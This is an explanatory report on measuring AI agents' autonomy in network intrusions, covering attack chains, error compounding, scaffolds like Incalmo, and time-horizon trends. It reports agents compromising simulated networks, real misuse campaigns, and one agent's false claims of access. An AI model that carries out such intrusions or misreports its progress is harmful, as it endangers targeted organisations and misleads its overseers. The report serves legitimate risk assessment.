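# Autonomy in AI Agents as a Measure of Cyber Risk

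## What it means for an AI agent to attack a network on its own

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a software tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. An agent can use this loop to repair a program or to break into a computer network. An agent's autonomy is how much of a task, from goal to result, it can complete without a person deciding or correcting anything. Judging the threat requires asking how much of an intrusion an agent can complete on its own.

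What AI agents are known to do on their own in a cyberattack has changed quickly. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) used autonomy to mean stringing together several actions without human intervention, and reported no evidence yet that language models could get through multiple phases of an attack this way. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report of early 2026 still held that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without humans. Then, in April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the model had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish in some of its attempts.

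### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs through. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out which machines on a test network run outdated software. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. It converts this text into tokens, which are numbered word fragments, and the model produces new tokens in reply. Once translated back into text, the reply is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the network's machines.

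The surrounding program, not the model, executes the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now contains a list of machines, and the model may next request a closer look at one of them. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message instead of another request.

Each step an AI agent takes depends on the results of earlier ones, so nobody has to write the sequence in advance. A person can approve all, some or none of the agent's tool requests without any change to the model.

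An agent's prompt grows with every step and can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one query. The window has to hold both the whole history and the new reply. When the history in Codex passes a set length, the program replaces it with a shorter version. If an agent finds a password early on and the shorter version leaves it out, the agent has to find it again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that recall also gets worse well before the window is full. It suggests that agents keep notes in files outside the window, or hand parts of the work to sub-agents that report back only a summary.

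The scaffold, the software around the model (Bolin calls it the harness), runs the tools, shortens the history and stores the notes. Autonomy is therefore a property of the model and the scaffold together, and a result for a model in one scaffold may not hold for the same model in a better one.

### From reconnaissance to the objective

Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain, an ordered series of stages. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, use the seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In reconnaissance, the attacker learns what the target owns and which of its systems face the internet. In weaponization, the attacker prepares something that can take advantage of a weakness, and delivery gets it to the target, by email for example. In exploitation, the attacker uses the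 weakness to gain access. Installation turns that access into a lasting foothold, and command and control is the channel through which the attacker directs it from outside. The last stage is actions on objectives, such as copying data or encrypting it for ransom.

The seven stages give little detail about what happens between the foothold and the objective. The first machine an attacker reaches often doesn't hold the valuable data, so the attacker has to move through the network, a tactic that the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attacker behaviour lists as lateral movement. *CyScenarioBench*, a test from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, treats this as a matter of judgement more than technique: the attacker has to work out which credentials open which machines, when to move on or search further, and how to avoid setting off an alarm. A mistake can go unnoticed for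 a long time before it leaves the attacker at a dead end.

Tests differ greatly in how much of an autonomous network attack they include. Narrow cyber tasks are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI points out that even expert-level exercises of this kind test specific skills in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to link many steps. Simulations still tend to leave out parts of a real operation. AISI's ranges, for example, had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have triggered an alert. Real operations also take longer. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that a multi-stage operation takes weeks or months of an expert's effort.

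### What counts as autonomy

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that no standard scale for autonomy exists. Several proposed scales are modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The scale in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), for example, ranges from Level 0, with no tools, to Level 5, at which a system handles every security task in all conditions without human intervention.

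*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. Its five levels correspond to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This makes autonomy a design decision, separate from capability. An agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, however capable it is, while a weak agent can have a lot of autonomy on a simple job.

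That definition is sensible for people who build products, but an estimate of threat also needs to measure how far the agent gets without help, because an attacker can choose the setting. Feng and colleagues propose a test that comes close to measuring this. The evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold *T*, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The result is the smallest amount of help *h* for which *p(h)* ≥ *T*, where *p(h)* is the success rate with that much help. The result depends on *T*, and an attacker who can retry easily may accept a low threshold. Most evaluations of autonomy instead rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

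Autonomy is easily confused with skill at a single step. Irregular warns that a model can do well at reconnaissance, exploitation and privilege escalation when each is a separate exercise, and still fail completely when it has to chain them. The individual scores don't measure whether the agent picks the right next step.

Uplift, the improvement a model gives to a human attacker who stays in charge, can be small where autonomy is large. The research organisation RAND has measured both on the same challenges. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI tools. The uplift on three complete attack chains was generally not statistically significant. AI access raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among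 novices and by 5 among technical participants. Nearly everybody failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI access also encountered refusals from the models.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. The agents ran on newer models than the participants had used, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from removing the person. In one case an agent also benefited from progress that a different model had left on the target. Separating the two effects would require running the older models as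 agents or giving people the newer ones as chatbots. Together, the two studies show that a disappointing uplift trial is not evidence of low autonomy, especially when its models are a generation old.

How much a user lets an agent do without approval is separate from how much the agent can do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. This increase came from users growing more comfortable as they gained experience, not from the model improving. Anthropic's researchers conclude that people grant less latitude than the models can handle. With offensive tools, people can grant too much. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) places 39 of 47 offensive systems at its Level 3, where they largely run without human approval, often inside sandboxes.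 That count describes how the systems are designed, not how well they work. Agents that need no approval can still fail, and the survey gives planning errors and lost context as the main causes.

Finally, speed is measured by how long the agent runs, whereas a time horizon, a common measure of autonomy, is based on how long a task would take a skilled human. An agent may finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes. Speed still matters for risk. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) argues that contests between agents and human experts overlook the most critical danger, which is how fast autonomous agents work and how easily many can be run at once. That argument assumes autonomy, because an agent that waits for a person after every result is limited to the person's pace, however fast the model is.

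### Four dimensions

Autonomy has several parts, and an agent can have one without the others. A classic computer worm can spread for months without human direction, but it repeats one fixed method of attack and stops wherever that method fails.

The part of autonomy that people measure most often is how long an agent works without intervention. Counting the agent's steps, or the time a person would need to complete them, is better than measuring elapsed time, because a stronger model may finish the same work sooner.

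The goal can also be more or less general. An agent told to "check whether this server has this flaw" has little to decide, while one told to "get the customer database" must decide most things itself, including what to look for and when the job is done.

Whether a long attempt succeeds tends to depend on how well the agent recovers from failure. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report describes failures such as issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation and being unable to get past simple errors without human help. In a mild case from RAND's test, a person had to clear hung processes, even though the obstacle was trivial.

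Autonomy also depends on whether an agent finds an attack path itself or follows one it was given. AISI describes a model that found, for less than £150 in tokens, a way for an ordinary user of a real system to reach other users' data. The path needed five independent steps in a row, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. An agent carrying out a human expert's five-step plan would leave similar traces on the system, but the expert would have done the hard part of the work.

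### One intrusion, three ways

A hypothetical freight company has a public website, a forgotten server that nobody has updated, and a customer database on a separate part of its network. An attacker wants a copy of the database. In each version below, the intrusion passes through the same machines and ends with the same theft.

*A human chooses every step.* The attacker examines the company's systems himself and notices the old server. He asks a model what software the server runs and what weaknesses it has, then decides to try one. The attempt fails. He works out why, asks for a correction and gets in. Once inside, he recognises that a stored password probably belongs to an administrator, and he chooses where to use it. The model has given him uplift by supplying knowledge and some code, but he plans the attack and directs the corrections, so the intrusion stops if he doesn't know what to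 ask next.

*A human approves a few decisions.* The attacker names the company and the database, and an agent does the work. It stops three times to ask him whether to go through the old server or the login page, whether the administrator's password is worth the risk of an alarm, and whether the files it has found are the ones he wanted. He spends perhaps ten minutes on the intrusion and could supervise several others the same afternoon. How much he contributes depends on whether he understands the questions.

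*A human gives only the goal.* The attacker types one sentence and comes back later. The agent finds the server, recovers from the failed attempt, recognises the password, looks for the database and checks that it is the right one. The attacker supplies the motive, the choice of victim, and the money and access to run the agent.

An agent's autonomy affects how many people could steal the same database. If a human must direct every step, only people with the skill and patience to run an intrusion can do it, and each can attend to a limited number of intrusions at once. If the agent needs only a goal, anyone who wants the data and can get hold of a capable agent could attack, and their budget limits how many attacks they can run at once.

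The version with approvals is the hardest to classify, and the documented cases so far resemble it more than the other two. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent needing only a simple approval to succeed is about as risky as one that needs no human input. But some approvals are far from simple. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses a campaign in which a state-backed group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Humans set the objectives and also had to check the results, because the agent regularly made false claims of access that a beginner might have believed. The attacker in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) contributed much less. In many of the recovered sessions, he typed vague requests and left Claude to find the weaknesses and write the code.

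Evidence from the target's side seldom shows whether an attack needed a skilled human operator. Analysts used to infer an attacker's skill from the range of techniques used, but in Anthropic's data on misuse, the least skilled actors used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The agent's share of the work is not a much better guide, because it doesn't show how much skill the rest requires. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* puts that share at 80 to 90% in the state-backed campaign. Almost anyone could mount such an attack if the remaining work consists of typing "yes", but the number of people who could do so has hardly changed if it takes a trained intruder's judgement.

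## Why long chains of steps defeat agents, and what lets them finish

Suppose an intrusion takes *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent succeeds at each with probability *p*. If the result of one step doesn't affect the others, the agent's chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes a 32-step chain about 19% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% finishes about 72.5% of the time.

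The formula also gives the longest chain an agent can complete at a chosen success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets *pᴴ* equal to the success rate *s* and solves for the number of steps, *H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a success rate of 50%, *H* is between 13 and 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step and about 69 steps at 99%, so an agent that makes a fifth as many errors can complete a chain about five times as long.

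These figures assume the agent never recovers from a failed step. If it notices every failure and can retry each step once, a step fails only when both tries fail. At 95% accuracy, both tries fail 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the agent finishes the 32-step chain about 92% of the time. Allowing one retry per step helps this agent more than raising its accuracy from 95% to 99% would. But if the agent notices only half of its failures, it finishes about 43% of the time.

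### Where the formula breaks down

Steps in a real task are rarely independent. If an agent makes no mistakes on half of the networks it attacks and fails 10% of steps on the other half, its average accuracy is 95%. With the same 5% error rate on every network, it would finish about 19% of 32-step attacks. It finishes about 52% instead, because all its errors occur on half of the networks.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of requests to software services, found a gap like this. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when tested on each one separately, which predicts a success rate of about 35% over 20 segments. The observed rate was 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from lenient grading, since the long tasks counted only the final segment and the earlier results it depended on. But models that handled the early segments of a task also tended to handle the later ones.

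Dependence also makes retries less useful. An agent that fails because it lacks a skill will probably fail again on the second try, so 92% is optimistic.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If one step has a 10% chance of success and the agent gets one try, its chance of finishing can't exceed 10%, however reliable it is on the other 31. But a network may have several routes to the same database. If two independent routes each have a 19% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 34%.

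Some errors can't be undone. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and scientific analysis. They flagged 65 unsafe actions, 75% of which were irreversible. One agent deleted the software packages installed on the machine it was using. Intruders can also ruin their own position. Repeated wrong passwords can lock an account, a failed exploit can crash the server it was supposed to open, and an alarm can bring in a defender. After any of these, a retry starts from a worse position than the first attempt.

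### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they carry out the plan badly. They gave each model the plan, along with a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On every turn the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

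Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a small, constant error rate doesn't explain this. The researchers tested whether the length of the text or the model's earlier mistakes caused the drop by rewriting the record of its earlier answers. When the record was entirely correct, very large models remained almost perfect at turn 100, so length wasn't the main problem for them. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the lower accuracy at turn 100 fell. They call this effect self-conditioning, and making the models larger didn't eliminate it. They suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

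Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before they answer, did much better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong record as with a correct one. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single reply. At a success rate of 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly completed no more than six.

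Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than breaking into a network, because it has one correct path and requires no decisions. Sinha and colleagues treat success at it as necessary but not sufficient for real work. In the more realistic runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, which included newer models, errors still came in clusters. In programming, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

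This could happen even if self-conditioning has not returned. A wrong command changes the machine as well as the prompt text, and may leave the machine in a bad state for the agent's next steps. Hard tasks also produce runs of errors whatever the agent has done before, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that task difficulty may explain part of such associations.

Deleting mistakes from the agent's record isn't always safe either. Keeping only the most recent turns helped the non-reasoning models in the adding task, where they needed only the latest total. But *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports an experiment on small models in which deleting a failed step made the agent more likely to repeat it and didn't improve its success rate. An intruder's agent with no record of a failed login, for example, might try the same password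 again.

### What helps an agent finish

Agents are poor at noticing their own mistakes. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent that made a mistake failed to solve the task 69.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases it never noticed the mistake. Without an error message, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

The environment made a large difference. Programming agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests showed them what to fix. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of theirs.

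During an intrusion, an agent gets a clear error when a password is rejected but no signal when it overlooks a password in a file. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a simulated survival game and found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when no error prompted them.

Agents recover from failures less often as the job grows. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a test of long tasks assembled from smaller ones, agents that failed a check recovered within three further checks 84.4% of the time on the smallest workloads and 69.6% on the largest. Allowing seven further checks instead of three raised each rate by only about 3.5 percentage points.

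When a step fails, the agent often needs a different plan rather than another try. Rahman and colleagues found that most invalid commands followed from an earlier mistake. Errors of reasoning or planning were the most common first mistake, in 46% of the runs that went wrong. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analysed 28 systems for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find weaknesses. Missing tools were easy to fix, but a problem persisted because agents couldn't judge how hard a path would be, and so couldn't tell when to abandon it. Models have improved at changing plans. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes Opus 4 as much better at changing its approach when something didn't work.

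The agent also has to remember what it has found. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that during one contest, a program filled Claude's screen with animated fish drawn in text characters. A person would have stopped the program, but Claude lost track of what it was doing. Notes kept outside the prompt help if they are correct. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early wrong assumption can persist in an agent's notes and partial results, making its later work consistent but wrong.

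An agent that can write or repair tools can continue when one is missing or broken. Claude Sonnet 4, tested with an ordinary command line, tried to write an exploit for a known flaw in the web software Apache Struts but got it wrong. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, wrote a working one from memory.

Finally, an attacker can spend more tokens. If each attempt has a 19% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 88% of the time. This holds only if the target doesn't react and each attempt can start afresh. Longer attempts can also help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance kept rising with the token budget.

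Extra tokens help with some tasks more than others. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divided a 20-disk puzzle into single moves and had the model vote on each one, which produced more than a million moves without an error. Each move in that puzzle follows from a simple rule, so most of the votes tend to be right. In an attack, ten copies of a model may all make the same wrong guess about where the database is, and voting wouldn't correct the error. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices whose consequences appear only in later work, and raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

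### Incalmo and the work a scaffold can take over

A scaffold can take over some of the steps from the model. The clearest demonstration is *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. They first gave models a command line and asked them to attack simulated networks. Between 47% and 90% of the tasks the models attempted were irrelevant to the attack, and the models carried out between 6% and 41% incorrectly. The output of every command stayed in the prompt, and a single command could add more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

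Incalmo is a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chooses among five kinds of task: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, or copy data out. Conventional programs then turn each request into the right commands. Incalmo also keeps a database of what the attack has discovered, which the model can query. Separate services work out possible attack paths and maintain control of the captured machines.

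With this layer, Claude Sonnet 4 captured at least one important machine or data set in 37 of 40 networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. With a command line and a prompt written with a security expert's help, the same model succeeded in 3. A network counted as a success if at least one of five trials succeeded, but Incalmo succeeded in all five on 28 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model use.

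In a copy of the 2017 Equifax breach, Sonnet 4 first broke into a web server that gave it no route further into the network. It then tried another, found stored credentials there and used them to reach 48 databases. The model had to recognise that the first server was no use and choose another route, but it didn't have to write the exploit or manage the connections. In terms of the formula, Incalmo reduced the number of steps the model had to get right and made each of them more reliable.

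Singer and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which mattered. On ten of the networks, none of ten models succeeded without the five high-level tasks, even though they could choose from 19 smaller ready-made actions. Without access to the database and the attack-path service, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. Small models with the full layer succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models with only a command line succeeded on two. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out all five kinds of task itself, it failed on all three networks tested.

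The 37 successes are therefore good evidence that models of that generation could plan an attack when other software did the technical work, but weak evidence that they could break into a company. The networks had known flaws and no defenders, and Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind.

Later models need Incalmo less. By January 2026, Anthropic had compared Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax network, giving each only a command line and standard security tools. Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine for files, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without scanning the target. Sonnet 4.5 stole data from the databases in 2 of 5 trials, but it still made no meaningful progress without Incalmo on 5 of the 9 networks tested.

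More recent work on different tests suggests the same. *Cochise* (2026) reports that researchers in autonomous penetration testing have replaced complex scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved, though extra layers still help smaller models on networks of several machines. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), GPT-5.5 running in Codex, without a security-specific scaffold, beat the 91% that PentestGPT v2, a purpose-built system, had scored with the older Opus 4.5. Those tests were web exercises on single machines, so they don't show whether a current model would need help on Incalmo's networks.

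Findings are mixed on how much the scaffold matters for general-purpose agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison on GAIA, a test for general assistants, in which switching scaffolds changed a single model's score by up to 28 percentage points.

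Both can be true because a scaffold matters most when it does something the model can't yet do reliably. The programming scaffolds all gave the model similar basic abilities, whereas Incalmo supplied skills the model lacked. Stronger models also have less to gain. Scores collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o in different programming scaffolds, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

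### Why a small gain can look like a sudden jump

Under the simple formula, an agent's progress through a 32-step attack improves much more steadily than its chance of finishing. The last column of the table below assumes that the agent notices every failure and can retry each step once.

| Success per step | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of finishing, no retries | Chance of finishing, one retry per step |
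|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 27% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 72.5% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72.5% | 99.7% |

Raising accuracy per step from 80% to 90% lets an agent get more than twice as far, but it still completes almost no attacks, so counting only completed attacks would miss the improvement. Completions become common as accuracy rises by another few points. Learning to notice and retry failures has an even larger effect. At 90% accuracy per step, it turns an agent that almost never finishes into one that usually does.

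Sinha and colleagues also argue that progress that looks slow on single-step tests can coincide with rapid growth in the number of steps an agent completes. To finish 16 steps of an attack half of the time, an agent needs about 95.8% accuracy per step. It needs 97.9% for 32 steps and 98.9% for 64, so each doubling takes about half the improvement of the previous one.

Some jumps have a more specific cause, which is that the agent learns to do a single step that had kept it from reaching the later ones. Sonnet 3.5 never scanned the Equifax network, so its score without Incalmo didn't measure how well it would have handled the later stages.

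The arithmetic also means that an agent that fails every attempt at a long attack may still be close to completing it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which under the formula corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per step. An agent with a rate of 90% would have about a 70% chance of failing all ten attempts, although it would be only six points behind on each step.

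## Measuring autonomy by the length of task completed

Counting completed attacks can hide progress, so researchers also test agents on many tasks that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to a full working day. The task length at which an agent starts to fail is its time horizon. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure for software work in March 2025. AISI and several independent researchers have since applied it to hacking.

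### From a set of tasks to one number

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's procedure. The current version has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that checks the result. METR recruits software engineers and times them, typically over about four attempts per task. It drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which limits the influence of one very slow engineer. (Times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes have a geometric mean of 60 minutes and an ordinary average of 70.) METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few engineers succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

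The agent then gets the same instructions and attempts each task several times without help. Every attempt is a pass or a fail, and the time the agent takes doesn't count. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A stronger agent has a higher *α*, and *β* is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two lowers the log odds as much as going from four hours to eight.

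At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is where log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*. At 80%, the odds are four to one and their natural logarithm is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is where log₂ *t* = (*α* − 1.386)/*β*. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on *β*.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length (*β* = 0.693). Its odds are one to one on a one-hour task, two to one (a 67% chance) on a half-hour task, and four to one (an 80% chance) on a 15-minute task. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. The best model in METR's first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had almost exactly these horizons, at 59 and 15 minutes.

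The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. If the odds of success fell to a quarter with each doubling of task length, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If they fell by only a third, it would be less than six minutes. A shallow slope means that the time a task takes a human is a weak guide to how hard it is for the agent, so the agent fails some short tasks and passes some long ones.

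An attacker who can keep trying can ignore the 80% horizon in favor of the 50% one, or an even lower threshold, only if the agent's failures are the kind that retrying can fix. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in 83% of cases in METR's repeated runs, a model either passed a given task every time or failed it every time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. A 50% success rate at a given task length is therefore partly a mixture of tasks the agent nearly always solves and tasks it nearly never solves, and retrying helps little with the second group.

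### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the compounding formula for chains of steps, with minutes in place of steps. If *h* is the 50% horizon, which acts like a radioactive half-life, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*h*, so doubling the length squares the success rate.

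Under this model, the 80% horizon for every agent is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, using the logistic slope from the example above.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success, logistic curve | Chance of success, constant failure rate |
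|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as the logistic one, better for some models and worse for others, though he ran no formal comparison. His curve predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 0.322 times its 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, and the difference is within the margin of error. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers how long tasks take people from how well models do on them, puts the 80% horizon of frontier models at about 40 minutes and the 50% horizon at about two hours, a ratio close to the one Ord predicts.

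The two curves are hard to tell apart up to the 50% horizon but differ greatly on long tasks. The difference matters for an attacker who has time to try repeatedly. With ten independent attempts at the eight-hour task, the agent would succeed at least once about 69% of the time under the logistic curve and 4% under Ord's.

The results of the engineers METR tested didn't fit a constant failure rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that pooling engineers of different ability would produce the same pattern.

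Ord later gave up the constant failure rate for agents too. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with an extra parameter, *k*. A *k* of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a *k* below 1 gives a rate that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were significantly below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If that is right, agents do better than Ord's first model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The 99% horizon is also almost unknown, because Hamilton's curve gives a value one-twentieth of that from METR's logistic curve, and the data don't show which is right.

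Zhao shows that a curve of this kind can't be used to determine how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks. With a single constant rate, it would be about 20% at two hours. The failure rate seems to fall only because the agent already fails nearly all of the harder tasks at one hour.

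Repeated runs of the same task contain more information, and Zhao used METR's to look for a falling rate. No model showed clear evidence of one. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed against a falling rate, while in the newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The analysis assumes, among other things, that longer tasks have the same mix of easy and hard cases as shorter ones, which the data can't confirm. Ord's rule of about a third is still useful for converting a 50% horizon into an 80% one, but it is much weaker support for claims about how agents fail or what they can do 99% of the time.

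### AISI's cyber series

AISI has the longest-running government series on hacking. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the method, which uses AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks. The tasks test skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites, and the longest would take an expert 12 hours.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. Each agent runs in a simple scaffold with at most 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI then fits a curve to the agent's success rates across task lengths. In this series, the horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI cautions that this figure holds for this set-up and token budget, and for tasks similar to those in the suite.

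AISI estimates the growth rate by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of models that were the most capable at their release. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% threshold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same doubling time and calls it an upper bound, meaning that progress might be faster. According to the report, the 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. By February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

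A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* in a year. A doubling time of 8 months gives a yearly factor of about 2.8, and 4.7 months gives about 5.9. At the slower rate, Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon would reach 45 minutes after one year and a little over two hours after two. At the faster rate, it would reach 94 minutes after one year and more than nine hours after two.

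The drop in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 was probably an acceleration, as AISI describes it, but the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. The series in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to early 2023 and uses experts' estimates of task length, while the February figure starts with the reasoning models. Some of the difference could come from leaving out the slower early years. The newer figure doesn't depend on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn.

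Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either doubling time predicted. In May 2026, AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It could no longer use its task suite to find out, because both models were solving nearly everything in it.

### Other series

METR's first study found that the 50% horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes doubling times from METR's updated suite, which are 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for models since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

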